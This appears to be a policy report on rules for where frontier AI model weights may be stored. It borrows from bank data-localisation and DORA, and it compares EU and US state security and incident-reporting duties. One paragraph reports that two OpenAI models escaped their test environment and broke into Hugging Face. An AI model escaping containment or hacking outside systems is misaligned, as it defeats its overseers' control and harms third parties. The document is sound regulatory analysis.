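Duplicate computing capacity would cost far more. A company that serves the whole world from a few sites can use the same chips for Europe's working day and then for America's. Suppose three countries, eight hours apart, each need 1,000 chips during the working day and 200 at other times. One shared pool needs:

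1,000 + 200 + 200 = 1,400 chips

If each country requires local processing, the developer needs 3,000, and most of them sit idle for two-thirds of the day. It could fill some of that time with less urgent work, if the rules allow that work to be done there. A duty to store a copy without running it would avoid this expense but be nearly useless to the country that imposed it.

Small markets would probably wait longest. Kimi K3's recommended minimum is 64 chips, however few people use the model. The main cloud companies had AI chips in only 33 countries in the study mentioned earlier, so a strict rule anywhere else would cut customers off until somebody built a suitable data centre. A developer short of chips would have little reason to send its next few hundred there. The payment companies described the same calculation, and chips cost far more than server space.

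The survey suggests that the main drawback of a strict rule for AI would also be suppliers leaving. The payment companies argued that localisation favours national suppliers that may be worse and more expensive. Foreign competitors could be expected to say this, but in India Paytm did expect to benefit. Most countries have no frontier AI developer to protect, but they do have companies that could run an open model on local chips without asking its developer. A strict hosting rule would therefore tend to push customers towards open models, many of them Chinese. A government that wanted to depend less on Washington might accept that, but it would have fewer closed models to fall back on if another supplier withdrew.

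## What a rule for weights could take from banking

A strict hosting rule would leave many chips idle and drive some suppliers out of small markets. Whether a government should accept these effects depends on what less burdensome tools of bank regulation could achieve and on what the law already requires of developers.

### Duties that already cover weights

Several laws already oblige frontier developers to protect their weights, and none of them restricts the countries where the weights may be. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has the most detailed list. Developers can follow the code to show that they comply with the AI Act or prove it in another way, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Under its security chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a signatory agrees to take these measures or others that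 achieve the same aims:

- keep a secure internal register of every device and location that stores the weights
- encrypt stored weights with at least 256-bit security, and decrypt them only into temporary memory
- check at least every six months which people and software have access
- protect the software that can reach the weights, for example by limiting how fast it sends out data
- run background checks on staff and contractors who might get access.

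The code also requires every signatory to plan for an outside attack by about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. Such a team is similar to the criminal groups at RAND's level SL3. Signatories must plan for insiders too, but they decide whether to expect state hackers. The security duties do not apply to a model that is weaker than one anyone can download.

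California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for developers with revenue above $500 million and models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The California law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires each developer to publish a framework that includes how it secures unreleased weights. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* require the same. DLA Piper (2026) compares when the three laws take effect.

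| | EU code | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Enforcement since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Who chooses the security measures | The code lists them | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Deadline for reporting stolen weights | 5 days | 15 days, if someone dies or is injured | 72 hours, if someone dies or is injured | 72 hours, if someone dies or is injured |
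| Who receives the report | The EU's AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American think tank AEI, defends the states' approach by arguing that AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason not to write safety tests into law, but a weaker one for leaving weight storage up to the developer, because encryption, access checks and lists of sites change slowly.

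### Exclusive and mirror storage

An exclusive rule for weights would require a developer to keep every copy in the state that made the rule. It could take copies out of reach of hostile host governments, and it would reduce the number of sites if the developer had many abroad. But two states cannot both impose it on the same weights:

1. State A requires every copy to be in A.
2. State B requires every copy to be in B.
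3. The developer must have at least one copy, or it has no model to sell.
4. That copy would have to be in both A and B, and no place is.

The developer can therefore obey only one of the two states and must leave the other's market.

A developer might try to avoid the conflict by fine-tuning the model slightly for each country, so that each file was technically different. A thief would gain almost as much from one version as from another, so a rule that allowed this would protect very little. A rule that also covered close variants would bring the conflict back. The two states could instead agree that a server room in B counts as A's territory, as with Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg. But B would have to give up the right to enter the room, and that right is probably one of its reasons for wanting the weights within its borders.

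An exclusive rule in A also conflicts with a mirror rule in B, because B requires a copy outside A. Mirror rules never conflict with each other, but if *n* states each require a copy at home, the developer needs at least *n* copies, or *n* + 1 if it also keeps one in a state that has no such rule.

Governments should not use mirror rules, which require a local copy, for closed weights. Each copy is another target for thieves, and a local copy would keep a model running during a foreign shutdown only if the host state also had the chips and the encryption key. An exclusive rule, which requires weights to stay in one country, can work for only one state at a time. A list of permitted countries, like the one in the American rule of January 2025, is more practical because a developer that faces two lists can host weights in any country on both.

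### Registers, contracts and examinations

A register of sites and suppliers is the easiest tool to borrow. The developer would list every site with a copy, the company that runs it, that company's owners, and the dates the copy arrived and was deleted. A supervisor could use the register to choose which sites to visit and to check that old copies were gone. Signatories to the EU code keep their register internally and do not have to send it to the AI Office, the European Commission unit that enforces the rules, although the office can ask for evidence of compliance.

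A complete register would be valuable to a spy, and it would leave out any copy the developer did not know about. The text that the Illinois Senate passed lets a developer require auditors to read sensitive material on its premises and stop them from copying it. A supervisor could read the register in the same way, which would partly address the risk of spying.

Contract clauses can bind companies outside a supervisor's jurisdiction. The developer's contract with a data centre could borrow DORA's clauses on location, notice and inspection, and add a duty to delete the weights when the contract ends. A cloud company that broke the contract could lose a large customer even if it had no office in the supervisor's country. Small developers may find it hard to get such terms from Amazon. Google runs Gemini in its own data centres and has no outside host to sign such a contract with, so a supervisor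 would have to place the same duties on Google directly.

Direct examination adds the most to what developers already do. An examiner would visit sites, read access logs and test whether the limits on outgoing data work. The EU code expects regular outside security reviews only if the developer's own expertise is inadequate, so a large company could decide that it doesn't need them. Illinois will be the first state to require a yearly independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). But that audit checks whether a developer follows its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass.

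California's law follows an approach described in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, in which government trusts companies to design their own safety practices but checks their claims. The checking is the weaker part, because California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports from developers but has no right under the law to enter a data centre.

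Examination is hardest abroad, where inspectors usually need consent. It also requires people who understand both AI and data centre security, and developers pay them far more than governments do.

### Customers, incidents and exits

To protect weights, the important identity checks are on those who could obtain a copy: the companies that host the model, their owners, and the staff and contractors with access. A developer could check a few hundred of these thoroughly. Checking every chatbot user, as banks check their customers, would be a poor way to protect weights. A developer could also verify organisations that want a model's most dangerous abilities, such as advanced hacking. With a list of approved organisations in June 2026, Anthropic might have kept them connected while it negotiated, if the order had allowed it.

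The law most clearly needs to change on incident reporting. In all three American states, a developer has to report a theft of weights as such only if it results in death or bodily injury. By then the thief may have had the file for months, and investigators would struggle to prove that a stolen copy caused the harm. The EU code asks for a report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes any unauthorised access to weights in secure storage, whether or not anyone has been hurt.

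A hacking incident in July 2026 showed how much can fall outside these definitions. Two OpenAI models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers publish AI models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state's law did not apply. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, the Chinese news site Yicai reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

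A better rule would cover any unauthorised copying of frontier weights, or any serious attempt at it, and require a first report within 24 hours. A developer cannot report a theft it has not noticed, but a prompt report would give governments and other companies time to prepare for an attacker who has a frontier model without safeguards.

Exit plans are useful to both the customers and the developer of a model. A bank or hospital that has a second supplier or a stored open model can test the change before it has to switch. A developer needs a plan for leaving a data centre. If only the developer holds the encryption key, it can make a stored copy unreadable by destroying the key, even if the host refuses to delete the file. This fails if the host copied the weights from memory while the model was running.

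### Limits on new business, and who could impose them

India's ban on new customers is the best penalty to borrow, but it would have to cover resellers' new customers and perhaps limit the growth of existing accounts. A card network grows mainly by issuing cards, while an AI developer can grow by selling more to existing customers. For example, a cloud company that already resold the model could add thousands of users under its old contract.

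A supervisor also needs something that it can legally withhold:

| Possible supervisor | What it could restrict | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The EU's AI Office | Sales of a model in the EU | Few examiners |
| New York's Department of Financial Services | The filing that a developer needs to operate in the state | Small fines for operating without it |
| US Commerce Department | Export licences and supplies of chips | No general control on weights since November 2026 |
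| Bank supervisors | Banks' use of a model | No hold on developers that do not sell to banks |
| A country with no frontier developer | Government contracts and purchases by licensed firms | A small market that a developer may leave |

The EU's powers come closest to India's. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2026 the Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the market as well as fine its developer. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. A sales ban would be severe, but a temporary limit on new customers would be a milder use of the same kind of power.

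New York comes closest to bank regulation in form, because its new office is part of the state department that supervises banks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the change in March 2026, according to MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026). From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The statement must list the developer's owners and New York offices, but the law does not mention the sites where the developer keeps weights. The office can ask for more information, so it could probably request a list of those sites without a new law.

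This filing is still much weaker than a banking licence. The office can fine a developer that operates without filing $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is at most 0.07% of the revenue of any company the law covers. The law does not describe any power to reject a complete statement because the developer's security is poor.

Congress could create a stronger supervisor. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September to create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. Penalties would be up to $250,000 per violation per day, or about $91 million a year for a single violation. Warner co-signed the 2018 letter that complained about India's localisation measures, so he is unlikely to want the board to copy them.

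### Twelve sites and sixty countries

Suppose an American developer keeps a closed model at twelve sites: six in the United States, two in Germany, two in Japan, one in India and one in Brazil. An American cloud company runs the Indian site, and a Brazilian company runs the one in Brazil. The developer serves sixty countries, including all 27 EU members. For simplicity, each site counts as one copy of the weights.

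If only India required exclusive storage, the developer could delete its eleven copies elsewhere and serve the whole world from one Indian site. It would almost certainly leave India instead and keep those eleven copies and the other 59 countries it serves. If all five host countries made the same rule, the developer could obey only one of them. It would probably obey the United States, keep its six copies there and lose the other four markets.

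If all sixty countries made mirror rules, 55 of them would need a new site:

12 + 55 = 67 copies

55 × 64 chips = 3,520 chips

The second line uses the minimum that Moonshot AI recommends for Kimi K3. The developer could reduce the number of copies to 60 by keeping only one in each country. If each site independently had a 1% chance of theft a year, the chance of at least one theft a year would rise from about 11% with 12 copies to about 49% with 67.

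If all 60 countries instead adopted a DORA-style rule for weights, and the EU's members shared a single overseer, no copies would have to move. The developer would have 34 supervisors, one for the EU and one for each of the 33 other countries. If each supervisor visited all 12 sites once a year, the developer would receive 408 visits. If they accepted one another's findings, it might receive only 12. EU inspectors could enter the two German sites by right but would need consent to enter the other 10.

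Under a licence rule like the American one of January 2025, the German, Japanese and Indian copies could stay if the sites were secure. The Brazilian copy would go to a Brazilian company, so it would need a licence, which officials would normally refuse. Customers in all sixty countries could still use the model over an API.

| Rule | Copies | Countries served | Supervisors | Orders it cannot obey together |
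|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive storage in India only | 11 | 59 | None, once it leaves India | None |
| Exclusive storage in all five host countries | 6 | 56 | 1 | 5, of which it can obey one |
| Mirror storage in all sixty | 60 to 67 | 60 | 60 | None |
| DORA-style rule in all sixty | 12 | 60 | 34 | None, unless its home state bars foreign examiners |
| American licence rule | 11 | 60 | 1 | None, unless Brazil demands a copy on a Brazilian company's servers |

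### When a location rule is worth having

A location rule makes most sense for a model that nobody outside the company uses yet. It needs no foreign copies to serve customers, so keeping it at a few domestic sites would be a small burden. Foreign intelligence services may also want it more than any model on sale. Other countries would have little reason to make competing rules, because none of their citizens or companies would depend on it.

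The rule could require a developer to keep an unreleased frontier model at a short list of sites in its home state or close allies, and to block logins to the weights from anywhere else. These requirements could end when the developer released the model. Security agencies could help protect this small number of sites with defences that would be too expensive to copy around the world.

The rule would mainly help by stopping a less careful developer from putting its best model where a hostile government could seize it, since a later audit could not undo a seizure. Careful developers may already do what the rule requires, and it would be awkward for a company that trained its models abroad or had researchers in several countries.

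After release, a list of permitted countries could serve the same purpose. It should exclude only states that are likely to take the weights, because the developer would lose customers and gain little security by excluding others.

### The case for access and audit

Rules on access and audit are better suited to most released models because they cover more of the ways weights are likely to leak. For example, limits on who can hold a copy apply in any country to people who receive the weights legitimately, who appear to have been the source of the Meta and Mistral leaks. Several states can also supervise the same copy, since German and American examiners can read the same access log even though only one of them could hold the only copy of the file.

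An audit may discover a theft only after it has happened, so examiners should spend most of their time on controls that prevent copying, such as limits on outgoing data and approval by several people, and test them before a theft occurs. These controls would not stop a host government from seizing the servers, so the list of permitted countries would also be needed.

A developer or its government may also refuse to give a foreign supervisor access. Under the North American trade agreement, a country whose regulators cannot get access to a bank's records abroad may eventually require local storage. Local storage would be the wrong fallback for weights because it would create another copy to steal. A country could instead bar the developer from taking new customers until its examiners got access.
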